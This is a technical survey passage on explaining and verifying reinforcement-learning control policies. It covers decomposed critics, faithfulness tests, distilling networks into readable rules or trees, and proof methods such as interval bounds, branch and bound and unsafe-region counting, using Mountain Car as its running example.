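In Mountain Car, Q₁ could predict the discounted reward for arriving and Q₂ the discounted penalty for using force. In the calculation above, the correct values are 61.1 and −3.9. SAC-D treats the bonus for randomness as another term. When its two critics disagree, it uses all the outputs from the critic with the lower total. Taking the lower value of each term separately made the estimates too low and hurt performance.

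A term's size is a poor guide to its effect on the action. If the arrival prediction is 61 for every possible force, it does not affect the actor's choice of force. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a term's *influence* by how much removing it would change the critic's slope at the current action. This change equals the size of the term's own slope. If the arrival term has a slope of −2 and the fuel term a slope of +0.2, arrival accounts for 91% of the influence and fuel for 9%.

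The team used these tools to find faults in training. In a lunar-landing task, the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown while the measured reward rose. This happened because the simulator waits many steps before giving the reward, and the agent's inputs don't change during the wait. Adding an input for the time since the lander stopped moving greatly improved the prediction. The predicted crash penalty was sometimes positive, which is impossible for a penalty. Forcing it to stay negative made the predictions easier to read but did not change how well the agent learned.

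In a two-legged walking task with obstacles, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward early in training, and the robots tended to stand still. Lowering the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raising it to 1 made the robots move forward sooner. This is better evidence than a plot alone, because the decomposition suggested a cause and changing that cause had the expected effect.

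Splitting the critic makes its task harder, and a simple version did clearly worse than SAC across eight environments. With the correction for the two critics and a method for balancing conflicting updates, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC on average, but its results varied more. Without the balancing method, rare early endings to the Ant robot's episodes caused large errors in the critic's estimates.

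The predictions also apply only to the current policy. Setting the fuel term's weight to zero in the formula doesn't predict how a policy trained without that term would behave. An auditor who receives an ordinary SAC agent could use the reward code to split each stored reward into its terms, then train new critics for the finished actor. Those critics might describe the actor well, but they would not be the ones used to train it.

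### Maps of the critic's loss

Another way to study the critic is to plot how its loss changes with its weights. A SAC critic for Mountain Car has 67,073 weights and biases, so a plot can show only a slice of the loss surface. In *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) save the critic's weights after every episode and find the two directions in which the weights varied most. They then compute the loss over a grid of points in the plane spanned by those directions and draw the path the weights took across it during training.

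The loss surface normally shifts during training because the states and targets change. The team fixes both, usually at their values from the last episode, and describes the resulting surface with three numbers: how steeply the loss rises around the final weights, how large the surrounding low area is, and how much the steepness depends on direction.

They applied this to balancing a pole on a cart and to turning a spacecraft, using an older actor-critic method that learns from each step as it happens. Stable and unstable training runs gave visibly different surfaces. They chose the runs as typical examples, so the comparison doesn't show how reliably a surface predicts failure. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning for Post-Capture Control in Space Debris Removal* (Liu, 2026) adapts the method to SAC, which has two critics and a replay buffer, and again finds different patterns between converging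 and diverging runs.

These maps may help a developer find out why training failed, but they are less useful for judging a finished policy. Fixing the targets produces a surface that training never descended, and a critic can reach a wide, smooth minimum and still estimate the return incorrectly.

### Tests of whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation can look sensible and still have little to do with the network. One check is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. If the result barely changes, it does not reflect anything the policy learned. Ahmed and colleagues did this with an untrained copy of OpenVLA, one of the robot models they studied, and could not name any features. The linear-region analysis does less well on this check, because if training raises the number of crossings by 50%, the untrained network already had about two-thirds of the final number.

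*Ablation* removes a part and measures the effect. If the velocity input of the small actor at the start of this section is fixed at zero, the actor always pushes the car towards position −0.5, and the car never leaves the valley. If the position input is fixed at −0.5 instead, the actor pushes in the direction of motion and the car still reaches the goal. Position received a credit of +0.482 for one force, but the car can reach the goal without that input. Researchers therefore have to state whether an ablation test measures the effect on the action or on the outcome. Cheng and colleagues also describe the reverse test, in which researchers remove the inputs marked as unimportant and check that performance hardly changes.

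*Clamping* holds an internal signal at a chosen value while the robot runs, so the effects of the change build up in the closed loop. Ahmed and colleagues clamped features named after directions of movement. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 directions, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping random features made little difference.

In another model, π0.5, strengthening a feature moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Clamping the feature labeled as movement in the positive x direction cut the share of steps with that movement from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. The label had correctly predicted the arm's movement in new episodes. A correlation can therefore pass a strict test on new data and still wrongly predict the effect of an intervention.

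Clamping also works on groups of ordinary neurons. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, picked neurons in OpenVLA associated with words for "fast" or "slow". Forcing the "fast" group on moved the simulated arm about 28% further, on average, than forcing the "slow" group on. The size of the effect varied widely between settings.

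Even features that pass these tests may not explain a failure. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write a short diagnosis from the record of named features. Its answers matched the record 85% to 89% of the time on OpenVLA, but the language model identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, because the named concepts did not cover every stage of the task.

For a Mountain Car actor with 512 hidden units, clamping each unit in turn from 100 starting positions takes 51,200 short runs, which an ordinary computer can manage. The clamped values should stay within the range that each unit reaches in normal runs, since a larger value may produce behaviour that the policy would never show on its own. The methods in this section have passed very different tests:

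| Method | Support so far | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and Shapley values | Exact or sampled calculation; removing inputs is the usual check | Agreement across reasonable baselines |
| Linear regions | Exact calculation | A link between the number of regions and behaviour |
| Phases | Regular order in recorded runs | Any intervention on the policy |
| Concept neurons | Match with a formula; changing the state | Changing the neuron alone |
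| Sparse features in larger models | New episodes, an untrained copy, clamping in simulation | The same tests on small actor-critic policies |
| Reward components | Measured returns; retraining with a changed weight | Accuracy for actions that are rare in the buffer |
| Critic loss maps | Differences between selected good and bad runs | Predicting failure in runs not chosen in advance |

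## Can the network be replaced by a policy that a person can read?

When a network is hard to explain, a developer can try to replace it with a readable policy. This can be a decision tree, a short list of rules, or a linear formula, which is a weighted sum of the inputs. One way is to train a network as usual and then fit a readable *surrogate policy* to copy it, with the network as the *teacher*. The other is to make the actor itself readable and train it directly by reinforcement learning.

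### Why copying recorded actions is not enough

The simplest form of imitation records the teacher's runs and fits the surrogate to the recorded states and actions. This ignores the closed loop, in which the surrogate's actions affect the states it sees next. Suppose a surrogate for Mountain Car makes a bad mistake in one out of every 1,000 states on the teacher's runs. Over 999 steps, it has a 63% chance of making at least one. The mistake can take the car to a state that the teacher never visited, where the surrogate has no examples and further mistakes are more likely. If one mistake can lose all later reward, the expected loss grows with the square of the run's length, because a longer run has more chances for a mistake and more reward left to lose.

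*DAgger* (dataset aggregation), which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced, collects examples where the surrogate actually goes:

1. Fit the surrogate to the teacher's runs.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up the teacher's action in each of those states and add the pairs to the data.
4. Refit the surrogate to all the data, and repeat from step 2.

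If the surrogate stalls halfway up the right slope, the next round of data contains the teacher's action for a stalled car. The original tests used a human driver as the teacher in a racing game and a planning program in Super Mario. Getting labels from a trained network takes less effort, since each label requires only one evaluation. But the surrogate may reach states that the network's training never covered, where the network's actions may be poor ones to copy.

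DAgger also treats every disagreement as equally serious. VIPER, the method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed for decision trees, gives more weight to states where a wrong action is costly:

```
weight of state s = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a
```

V(s) is the teacher's expected return from state s. In the version of Mountain Car with three actions, suppose the Q-values are 57, 56.8 and 56.5 in one state and 57, 40 and 20 in another. If the teacher takes the best action, V(s) is 57 in both states. Subtracting the lowest Q-value in each state gives weights of 0.5 and 37, so VIPER draws the second state 74 times as often when it fits the tree.

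Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which choosing the policy that agrees most often with the teacher selects the wrong one. A policy that always goes left gets no reward, even though the share of steps on which it disagrees with the teacher shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. A policy that always goes right gets almost as much reward as the teacher but disagrees with it on a fixed share of steps.

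VIPER's trees played a version of the video game Pong perfectly with fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth the size of DAgger's trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance. The 2018 work was intended for verification, and a solver can check a tree with hundreds of nodes that is far too long for a person to read. For a simplified Pong, the solver found a case in which the tree lost, and the team fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer.

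Both methods need a teacher that can label new states. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) instead fits a linear policy to a fixed set of recorded runs, giving more weight to actions that matter for the return. Its motivating example is a trading agent whose choice between buying and waiting matters little except at a few moments when prices jump. The guarantee on the linear policy's return subtracts γ/(2(1−γ)³) times the square of the largest difference between that policy and the original. With γ = 0.99 that factor is 495,000, so the guarantee means little unless the policies are almost identical.

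### Linear rules around reference points

An ordinary decision tree outputs one fixed action per leaf, so it can only approximate a smoothly changing force in steps. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses linear formulas instead. Each formula is attached to a reference point, or *codeword*, in the state space, and the surrogate applies the formula of the codeword nearest to the current state.

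The algorithm starts with one formula, fitted to 100 episodes from a TD3 teacher. In each region, it takes the states that lie more than a set distance from the codeword and computes the action that the formula gives there. TD3's critic then rates these actions. The algorithm groups the lowest-rated states into clusters, makes the cluster centres new codewords, and refits all the formulas. For comparison, the team also ran a version that picks new codewords at random. The table gives averages over 20 runs, with the number of formulas in brackets:

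| Task | TD3 return | Critic-guided surrogate | Random surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal on a flat square | 15.2 | 13.5 (3.6) | 13.4 (6.4) |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 (5.8) | 91.9 (14.4) |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 (55.9) | 160.8 (152.0) |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 (116.7) | 195.1 (363.8) |

The critic's guidance mainly reduces the number of formulas. It clearly improves the return only on the walker, where the surrogate's return is still more than a quarter below TD3's. The walker has 24 inputs and four motors, so its 117 formulas and codewords contain about 14,500 numbers, too many for a person to read.

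The selection rule ranks states by the critic's estimate, but a state far from the goal can have a low estimate even if the formula copies the teacher perfectly. VIPER avoids this problem because its weight compares values within one state. The critic is also least reliable for actions that are rare in the replay buffer, and a surrogate's mistakes may well be such actions. The data come only from the teacher's runs, so nothing corrects the formula if it drifts away from the states the teacher visited.

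### Reading three rules for Mountain Car

With a larger minimum distance between codewords, one run on Mountain Car produced just three formulas, with x for position and v for velocity:

```
codeword (−0.880, 0.002):   force = −8.972x + 30.034v − 6.660
codeword (−0.573, 0.000):   force = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567
codeword (−0.175, 0.044):   force = 1
```

The paper prints the last position as −175, which must be a misprint for −0.175. Position varies about 13 times as much as velocity, so the nearest codeword depends almost entirely on position. The regions are nearly vertical strips that meet at positions of about −0.73 and −0.37.

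All permitted starts, from −0.6 to −0.4, lie in the middle strip. For a car at rest, the middle formula gives −0.46 at one end of that range and −0.83 at the other. These two calculations are enough for a reader to establish that the car always sets off to the left. The formula pushes right only when the car is already moving right fast enough, which at a position of −0.52 means faster than 0.015. In the left strip, the force can turn right while the car is still climbing towards the wall, which slows the climb. This happens at about −0.83 in the paper's sample run. In the right strip, the car pushes right at full force.

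The formulas can also be used to calculate where the car would get stuck. A car at rest stays put if the engine cancels gravity, which requires a force of (5/3) · cos(3x). The middle formula meets this condition at −0.612, and the right formula at −0.309. Both points lie outside the range of permitted starting positions, but the first is close enough to delay a car that starts near it. A car that starts at −0.6 has a velocity of only 0.00012 after one step, compared with 0.0011 for a car that starts at −0.5. It still gets away, because the middle formula amplifies any movement. The TD3 network may not have these resting points.

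### Slanted boundaries and merged rules

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) imitates DDPG policies with an oblique decision tree. Each branch compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, so in Mountain Car a single branch can divide the plane of positions and velocities along a slanted line. An ordinary tree tests only one input at each branch, so it needs many branches to approximate that line.

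The program clusters the states from the teacher's runs, so that regions with many states do not dominate, and samples new states around the cluster centres. It labels the new states with the teacher's actions and grows the tree, with a linear formula in every leaf. It then removes coefficients that have little effect and merges neighbouring leaves if one formula fits both well enough. A DAgger loop adds states where the tree and the teacher differ strongly.

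In one Mountain Car example, only two rules remain, with both inputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

```
rule 1:  force = 0.8x + 0.4
rule 2:  force = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9
```

Rule 1 always outputs at least 0.4, which pushes right, and rule 2 always outputs at most −0.3, which pushes left, so their formulas determine only how hard the policy pushes. The conditions that select between the rules determine when it pushes in each direction, and these also involve weighted sums of position and velocity.

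The team trained three teachers for each of nine tasks and three surrogates for each teacher. On Mountain Car, the surrogate reached 98% of the teacher's return with a size of 24, counting coefficients and conditions. An ordinary tree needed a size of 185 to reach 99%. On HalfCheetah, the surrogate reached 84% with a size of 3,215.

In the experiments, removing DAgger reduced a surrogate's return on a simulated swimmer task from 90% to 72% of the teacher's at the same tree depth. It made no difference on a pendulum task.

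### Training a readable policy directly

*SMOSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2025) trains its policy without a teacher. The actor consists of eight linear formulas, called experts, and a linear router that scores each expert in the current state. Only the highest-scoring expert sets the action. SAC trains the router and the experts together, with an extra penalty that keeps all eight experts in use. The critic remains an ordinary neural network.

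On Walker2d, this actor scored 4,224 on average with 1,872 parameters, while a standard SAC actor with about 73,000 scored 4,358. The gap was much larger on HalfCheetah, at 7,310 against 11,810. Size explains only part of that gap, since a neural actor with about as many parameters as the readable one scored 8,992. On Ant, the small neural actor scored 4,894 and the readable actor 3,245, but on Walker2d the readable actor did slightly better than the neural one of similar size. Mastikhina and colleagues' experiments with small actors suggest that combining the critics differently might narrow the remaining gaps, but nobody has shown this for linear experts.

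Vincze and colleagues also compared their results with programs found by evolutionary search, using returns they read off published plots. Their method did better on five tasks and far worse on the swimmer, where its return was 45, compared with about 280 for evolutionary search.

| Method | Task | Share of the network's return | Size of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deproost and colleagues | Mountain Car | 97% (TD3) | about 30 |
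| Deproost and colleagues | Two-legged walker | 72% (TD3) | about 14,500 |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | Mountain Car | 98% (DDPG) | 24 |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 84% (DDPG) | 3,215 |
| Vincze and colleagues | Walker2d | 97% (SAC) | 1,872 |
| Vincze and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 62% (SAC) | 1,872 |

The percentages do not rank the methods, because a weak teacher is easier to match than a strong one.

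Even eight linear experts are hard to understand as a whole. The SMOSE paper interprets all eight for a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target. It finds that expert 4 tends to move the arm away from the target, and suggests that a similar movement by expert 3 builds momentum for the experts that act next. This suggestion is a guess about closed-loop behavior, and testing it requires the arm's dynamics. The weights can also be misread. For expert 2, the written formula for the second joint and the chart of its weights have opposite signs in two of three terms, and the interpretation depends on those signs. The paper also fits decision trees to the router's choices to make them easier to follow, which again introduces a surrogate.

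### Rules from Shapley values

A list of Shapley values for single actions does not let anyone reproduce the policy. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, try to turn them into a rule. They compute the Shapley values of every input in many states and cluster the states by these values, with one cluster per action. They then look for states on the border between two clusters and fit a line through them. For a network that balances a pole on a cart, the result is a boundary such as:

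```
−0.5 · position − 0.687 · velocity − 1.09 · angle − angular velocity − 0.018 = 0
```

The policy pushes the cart in one direction on one side of this boundary and in the opposite direction on the other. The method requires a small set of discrete actions, so it works for the three-action Mountain Car but not directly for a continuous force.

It is also unclear what the Shapley values add, since a program can fit a boundary directly to the recorded actions. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), which extends the approach to video games, fits its surrogate to all recorded states and actions. It still computes Shapley values to describe which inputs matter, but does not use them to fit the surrogate.

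### Measuring whether a policy is readable

Most of these papers use size as a measure of readability. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses the time a policy takes to compute an action and the memory it needs as stand-ins for simulatability. The study distilled networks into about 40,000 small policies. Policies that were more readable by these measures sometimes achieved higher reward than less readable ones, and no type of policy had the best trade-off between readability and reward on every task. Smaller networks were also quicker to verify.

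Such measures don't reflect whether the inputs mean anything. In a tree that Qian and colleagues fitted for the game Ms. Pac-Man, the first test is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The 16 features come from a neural network and have no names, so a person can follow the tree to an action without learning anything about ghosts or pellets.

Decision trees also become hard to read at sizes well below those of the surrogates for legged robots. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a small tree for balancing a pole that a reader can understand as four paths. A 29-node tree for the harder task of swinging the pole up was possibly too large to understand fully, though its parts still made sense; for instance, its first tests divide the track into three stretches. Pruning can help a little. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree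 pruning* (2026) cut a pole-balancing tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance, but according to the paper, only user studies can show whether people understand the smaller tree better.

Good user studies are scarce. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked 19 AI experts which of four policies for Pong they found most interpretable. They were told, "You do not have to carefully read them", so their answers are first impressions. The *ReShap* study is closer to a test of understanding. Its 50 participants work out which action the tree gives in selected game states, then rate how much they trust it. Neither study tests whether a reader can predict a whole run or find a fault, as an inspector must. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models as judges. On Mountain Car, the models gave the oblique rules 4.3 out of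 5 and ordinary trees 2.1, but the team has not yet checked these scores against human judgment.

### Does a surrogate explain the network?

A surrogate explains only its own actions. Vincze and colleagues argue that a simpler policy may have to solve the task with a different strategy, and that small differences in action grow over a run. With the three Mountain Car formulas, for example, an inspector who found the resting point at −0.612 and reported it as a fault of the TD3 network could easily be wrong.

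The developer can answer this objection by deploying the surrogate and discarding the network. The surrogate's formulas then have to do the task well enough, but they don't have to match the network closely. On Mountain Car they do well enough, with a return about three points lower than the network's. On the two-legged walker, the return is more than a quarter lower. The surrogate also needs its own tests and proofs.

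If a developer shows an auditor the surrogate but ships the network, the objection still applies. The auditor can still use the surrogate to decide where to look for faults in the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took rules from their surrogates, mirrored the conditions, and forced the original policy to follow the mirrored rules. On the swimmer, whose body is symmetrical, this raised the return by up to 4.2%, so the network had evidently not learned to treat mirrored situations alike. This finding does not depend on the surrogate being faithful, because the team measured the effect on the network's own runs.

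### High fidelity can hide a dangerous difference

Researchers usually report fidelity as the share of states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action, or as the average squared difference between their actions. Neither measure reliably predicts how well the surrogate performs. On a lunar-landing task, a tree by Qian and colleagues agreed with the network in 78% of states but achieved only 46% of the network's return. Another surrogate agreed in only 73% of states but achieved 198% of the network's return.

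With continuous actions, a low error also does not guarantee a high return. In the *ORCAID* experiments on balancing two linked poles, one surrogate had an average squared error of 0.012 and slightly exceeded the teacher's return. Surrogates from Cubist, an older rule-learning program, had the same error but reached only 51% to 69% of the teacher's return. With a single pole, allowing Cubist two rules instead of one lowered the error from 0.017 to 0.012 but also lowered the return from 101% to 63% of the teacher's.

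Safety is even harder to judge from an average. Suppose that hitting the left wall in Mountain Car would damage the car. An inspector compares a network and its surrogate over 1,000 runs of 100 steps, and in ten of the runs the car reaches position −1.1 while moving left at a speed of 0.02. The network then pushes right at full force and stops the car at about −1.14, but the surrogate pushes left at full force and the car hits the wall six steps later.

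If the two policies agree everywhere else, they differ in only 60 of 100,000 steps, which is 99.94% agreement. The average squared error is 0.0024, about a seventh of the error of the *ORCAID* surrogate for Mountain Car. Yet the surrogate tested here crashes in all ten of the runs that required braking. These crashes would barely affect the return, because the standard reward has no penalty for hitting the wall. For the same reason, VIPER would not give these states extra weight. The developer has to decide in advance which states are dangerous, sample enough of them, and report the largest error there separately from the average.

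## What can be proved about a single decision of the network?

Comparing policies on sampled states leaves gaps between the samples, which a proof can close. The simplest properties to prove are *step-wise*: for every input in a chosen set, the network's output stays in an allowed set. Suppose again that hitting the left wall would damage the Mountain Car. The developer might require that the policy never pushes left when the car is near that wall and not already moving away from it:

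```
for every position from −1.2 to −1.1 and every velocity from −0.07 to 0:   force ≥ 0
```

Checking this takes only the actor.

The small actor from the section on looking inside networks, force = tanh(100·v − 5·(x + 0.5)), fails the check. The force always has the same sign as the sum inside tanh, so checking the sum is enough. The sum is smallest at the lowest velocity and the highest position in the set, where it equals 100 × (−0.07) − 5 × (−0.6) = −4 and the force is −0.999. A linear sum always takes its extreme values at the corners of such a set, so it only has to be evaluated at the four corners. The output of a network with ReLU units can be lower between the corners than at any of them, so such a network needs other methods.

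### Interval bounds by hand

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

```
a = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x),   x between 0 and 1
```

Neither unit changes its input in this range, so a is always (x + 1) − x = 1. Interval bound propagation works through the network one operation at a time and keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each:

```
x + 1 lies in [1, 2],   so ReLU(x + 1) lies in [1, 2]
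x lies in [0, 1],       so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]
a lies in [1 − 1, 2 − 0] = [0, 2]
```

For a to be 0, both units would have to output 1, but the first does so only at x = 0 and the second only at x = 1. The intervals do not reflect the fact that both units receive the same x. Landers and Doryab (2023) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* that interval bounds can be far too wide because they ignore such dependencies. The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones.

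An over-approximation can prove a property but cannot refute one. The bounds [0, 2] prove that a never exceeds 3. They leave open whether a is always at least 0.4, because the values below 0.4 may be impossible. Splitting the input range in half settles it:

```
x in [0, 0.5]:   a lies in [1 − 0.5, 1.5 − 0] = [0.5, 1.5]
x in [0.5, 1]:   a lies in [1.5 − 1, 2 − 0.5] = [0.5, 1.5]
```

With n equal pieces the bounds are 1 − 1/n and 1 + 1/n, so proving that a is at least 0.9 takes ten pieces. As with plotting a policy on a grid, the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs, and dividing each input into ten pieces would make 10¹⁸ boxes for the two-legged walker. Interval bounds for each box take only about as much computation as running the network once, but *SafeAdapt* (2026) notes that they loosen as the network gets deeper.

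### Straight lines instead of numbers

*Linear relaxation* bounds each unit's output by linear functions of x, so the bounds keep track of how the units depend on the same input. When x is between 0 and 1, these bounds are exact, and subtracting them gives (x + 1) − x = 1 without any splitting.

Looseness enters only at units that can switch on or off within the range. If x runs from −1 to 1, the second unit switches at 0. Its output never rises above the line (x + 1)/2 and never falls below the line kx, for any k between 0 and 1:

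```
lower bound on a:             (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2,   which is at least 0
upper bound on a, with k = 0: (x + 1) − 0 = x + 1,               which is at most 2
upper bound on a, with k = 1: (x + 1) − x = 1
```

The true range of a is 0 to 1. A slope of k = 1 gives these exact bounds, k = 0 raises the upper bound to 2, and plain intervals give −1 to 2. A verifier can therefore tighten its bounds by searching for good slopes, as the tool α,β-CROWN does by gradient ascent. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition that year.

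*Branch and bound* combines such bounds with splitting:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the whole input set.
2. If they lie inside the allowed set, the property holds there.
3. Otherwise, try some inputs from the set. If one breaks the property, stop and report it.
4. If none does, split the set and repeat for each part.

A verifier can also split on a unit instead of an input. In the example, it would treat x < 0, where a = x + 1, separately from x ≥ 0, where a = 1. The better split depends on the network, but splitting the inputs often works well when there are few of them. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) bounded the output of small steering networks as a single number, the strength of fog or darkness, varied from 0 to 1. Splitting that range into 16 pieces helped more than a more elaborate bounding method, which took far longer and gained almost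 nothing.

When the bounds are still too wide, searching for extreme outputs can help show how much of the width reflects outputs the network can actually produce. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) compares its bounds on a robot's movements with the largest deviation found by 50 directed searches and 1,000 random samples. The true worst case lies between that deviation and the bound.

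### Exact solvers

An exact solver takes the network and the opposite of the property as a set of constraints, then looks for an input that satisfies them all. To prove that a is at least 0.9 for x between 0 and 1, it looks for an x in that range with a < 0.9. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so two units give four cases. When x is above 0, only the case with both units on is possible, and it gives a = 1, which is also the value at x = 0. No input in the range has a < 0.9, so the property holds. If one did, the solver would return it as a counterexample.

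Landers and Doryab call a method *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can prove everything that is true. A single pass of interval bounds is sound but incomplete. Exact solvers are both sound and complete, but take longer. A standard SAC actor has 512 hidden units, each either on or off, which gives 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations. Most of these cannot occur, and solvers usually start by computing bounds to find units that stay on or stay off across the whole input set.

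An auditor can check a counterexample by running the network once on the reported input. A counterexample that passes this check may still be a false alarm if the input can never occur. For example, the set near the wall includes cars at position −1.2 that are moving left, which no run can produce because the wall stops the car. There is no such quick check when a tool reports that the property holds, so the auditor has to trust the tool. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and an early prototype 955 times. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an auditor can at least repeat the check with a second, unrelated tool.

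### What NP-hardness means in practice

Deciding whether a ReLU network breaks a property somewhere in a set of inputs is NP-hard, because such a network can encode any 3-SAT problem. The task in 3-SAT is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network can have one such unit per clause, add up the failures, and use a few more units to rule out in-between values such as 0.5. An input with no failures then exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A method that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

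This result concerns the worst case over all networks, so developers cannot count on a verifier to finish as networks grow, but any particular trained controller may not be a hard case. The competition includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and at least two tools solved them all. Three tools also solved all 186 problems on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units and five inputs, within 116 seconds each. When researchers first posed these problems, some runs took days and others never finished.

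Verification can be hard even for networks that nobody designed to be hard to verify. The best tool solved only 38 of 60 problems about image classifiers, but their proposer had picked them for difficulty from a collection of 60,000. α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve 18 of them within 1,000 seconds. On the full collection, it ran out of time on 5%.

The prospects for proof are better when a controller has few inputs. In one competition problem, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using its sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that describe the surroundings. Tools must prove that the network's output stays within a fixed margin of a linear formula throughout a region. Nine tools solved all 60 cases, and the margin held in 59. Such a proof limits how far a surrogate, here the linear formula, can differ from the network in that region, which the usual fidelity scores do not.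 The network contains an image generator in place of a camera, so the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

### Finding every unsafe input

A single counterexample does not show how much of the input set is unsafe. A policy that fails in one corner of the set and a policy that fails in half of it both get the answer "violated". For the small Mountain Car actor, the unsafe part is easy to find:

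```
force < 0   exactly when   v < 0.05·(x + 0.5)
```

The boundary is a straight line from a velocity of −0.035 at position −1.2 to −0.03 at position −1.1. The unsafe states below it make up 54% of the set. The actor pushes left only when the car is moving left faster than about 0.03, so the developer knows where to collect more data or add a penalty.

A ReLU network can have a different boundary in each of its linear regions, so the full answer may have thousands of pieces. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that counting the unsafe inputs is #P-complete. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because the count also answers that question.

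Approximate methods give up part of the answer for speed. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares the share of the unsafe set that each method found:

| Task | Method | Share of unsafe set | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
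| Dubin's rejoin (formation flying) | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, PREMAP was about 500 times faster than the exact method but missed 9.2% of the unsafe set. This approximation is good enough for deciding where to retrain, but an operator could not treat the remaining states as safe. Showing that they are safe requires an outer bound, which contains every unsafe input and perhaps some safe ones. RF-ProVe is even faster on both tasks where the table lists it, because it uses random sampling and allows a small error.

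All the policies in this comparison choose from a short list of actions, so "unsafe" means that the wrong action gets the highest score. If a policy instead outputs a continuous force, the developer has to choose a threshold, and the unsafe set changes with it.

### Proofs about continuous outputs

For many states, nobody knows the right force, so there is no obvious set of allowed forces. A developer can still state how the force should change between similar states. In Mountain Car, for example, a slightly higher velocity at the same position should not make the policy push much harder to the left. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues check such properties with a tool called diffRL (*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, 2026). The tool takes two copies of the network, gives them inputs that differ by a small bounded amount, and passes the pair to existing solvers.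 Both inputs can range over a large region, so the developer doesn't have to pick individual states to check.

One of their agents, Aurora, has a continuous output. It controls how fast a computer sends data over a network, using nine measurements of delay and successful delivery. Its network outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A positive action raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. The team tested three properties:

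- A higher share of delivered packets should not turn a clear increase in the rate into a clear decrease.
- Neither should a shorter delay.
- Small changes to any of the inputs should not reverse the direction either way.

The inputs could change by at most 0.01, and a "clear" change meant a mean of at least 0.25 in either direction.

With each input limited to 70% of its range, three different solvers proved all three properties. Over the full ranges, two of them reached the ten-minute limit without an answer, and the third found counterexamples to all three properties. Because the network has nine inputs, limiting each to 70% of its range leaves only 0.7⁹, or 4%, of the input space's volume. An auditor should therefore ask for the exact input ranges behind any proof.

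The original Aurora used tanh in its hidden layers, which many verifiers cannot handle, so the verification results apply only to a version retrained with ReLU units. The tanh at the output of a SAC or TD3 actor is much less of a problem because tanh always increases with its input, so the verifier can bound that input and apply tanh to both bounds.

### Proofs during training

Zangooei and colleagues also tracked whether properties held during training, but only for Pensieve, an agent that picks one of six video qualities. One property was that a faster connection should not lead to a much lower quality. They split it into six queries and tested these at six checkpoints, from the untrained network to 150,000 training steps. For the larger of two networks, violations were more common early on, and the share of proved queries grew with training. But a few violations remained at the end, and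 some queries that the solvers had proved at an earlier checkpoint no longer held after further training.

The smaller network had about a quarter of the weights and earned nearly the same reward. About 45% fewer of its queries ended without an answer.

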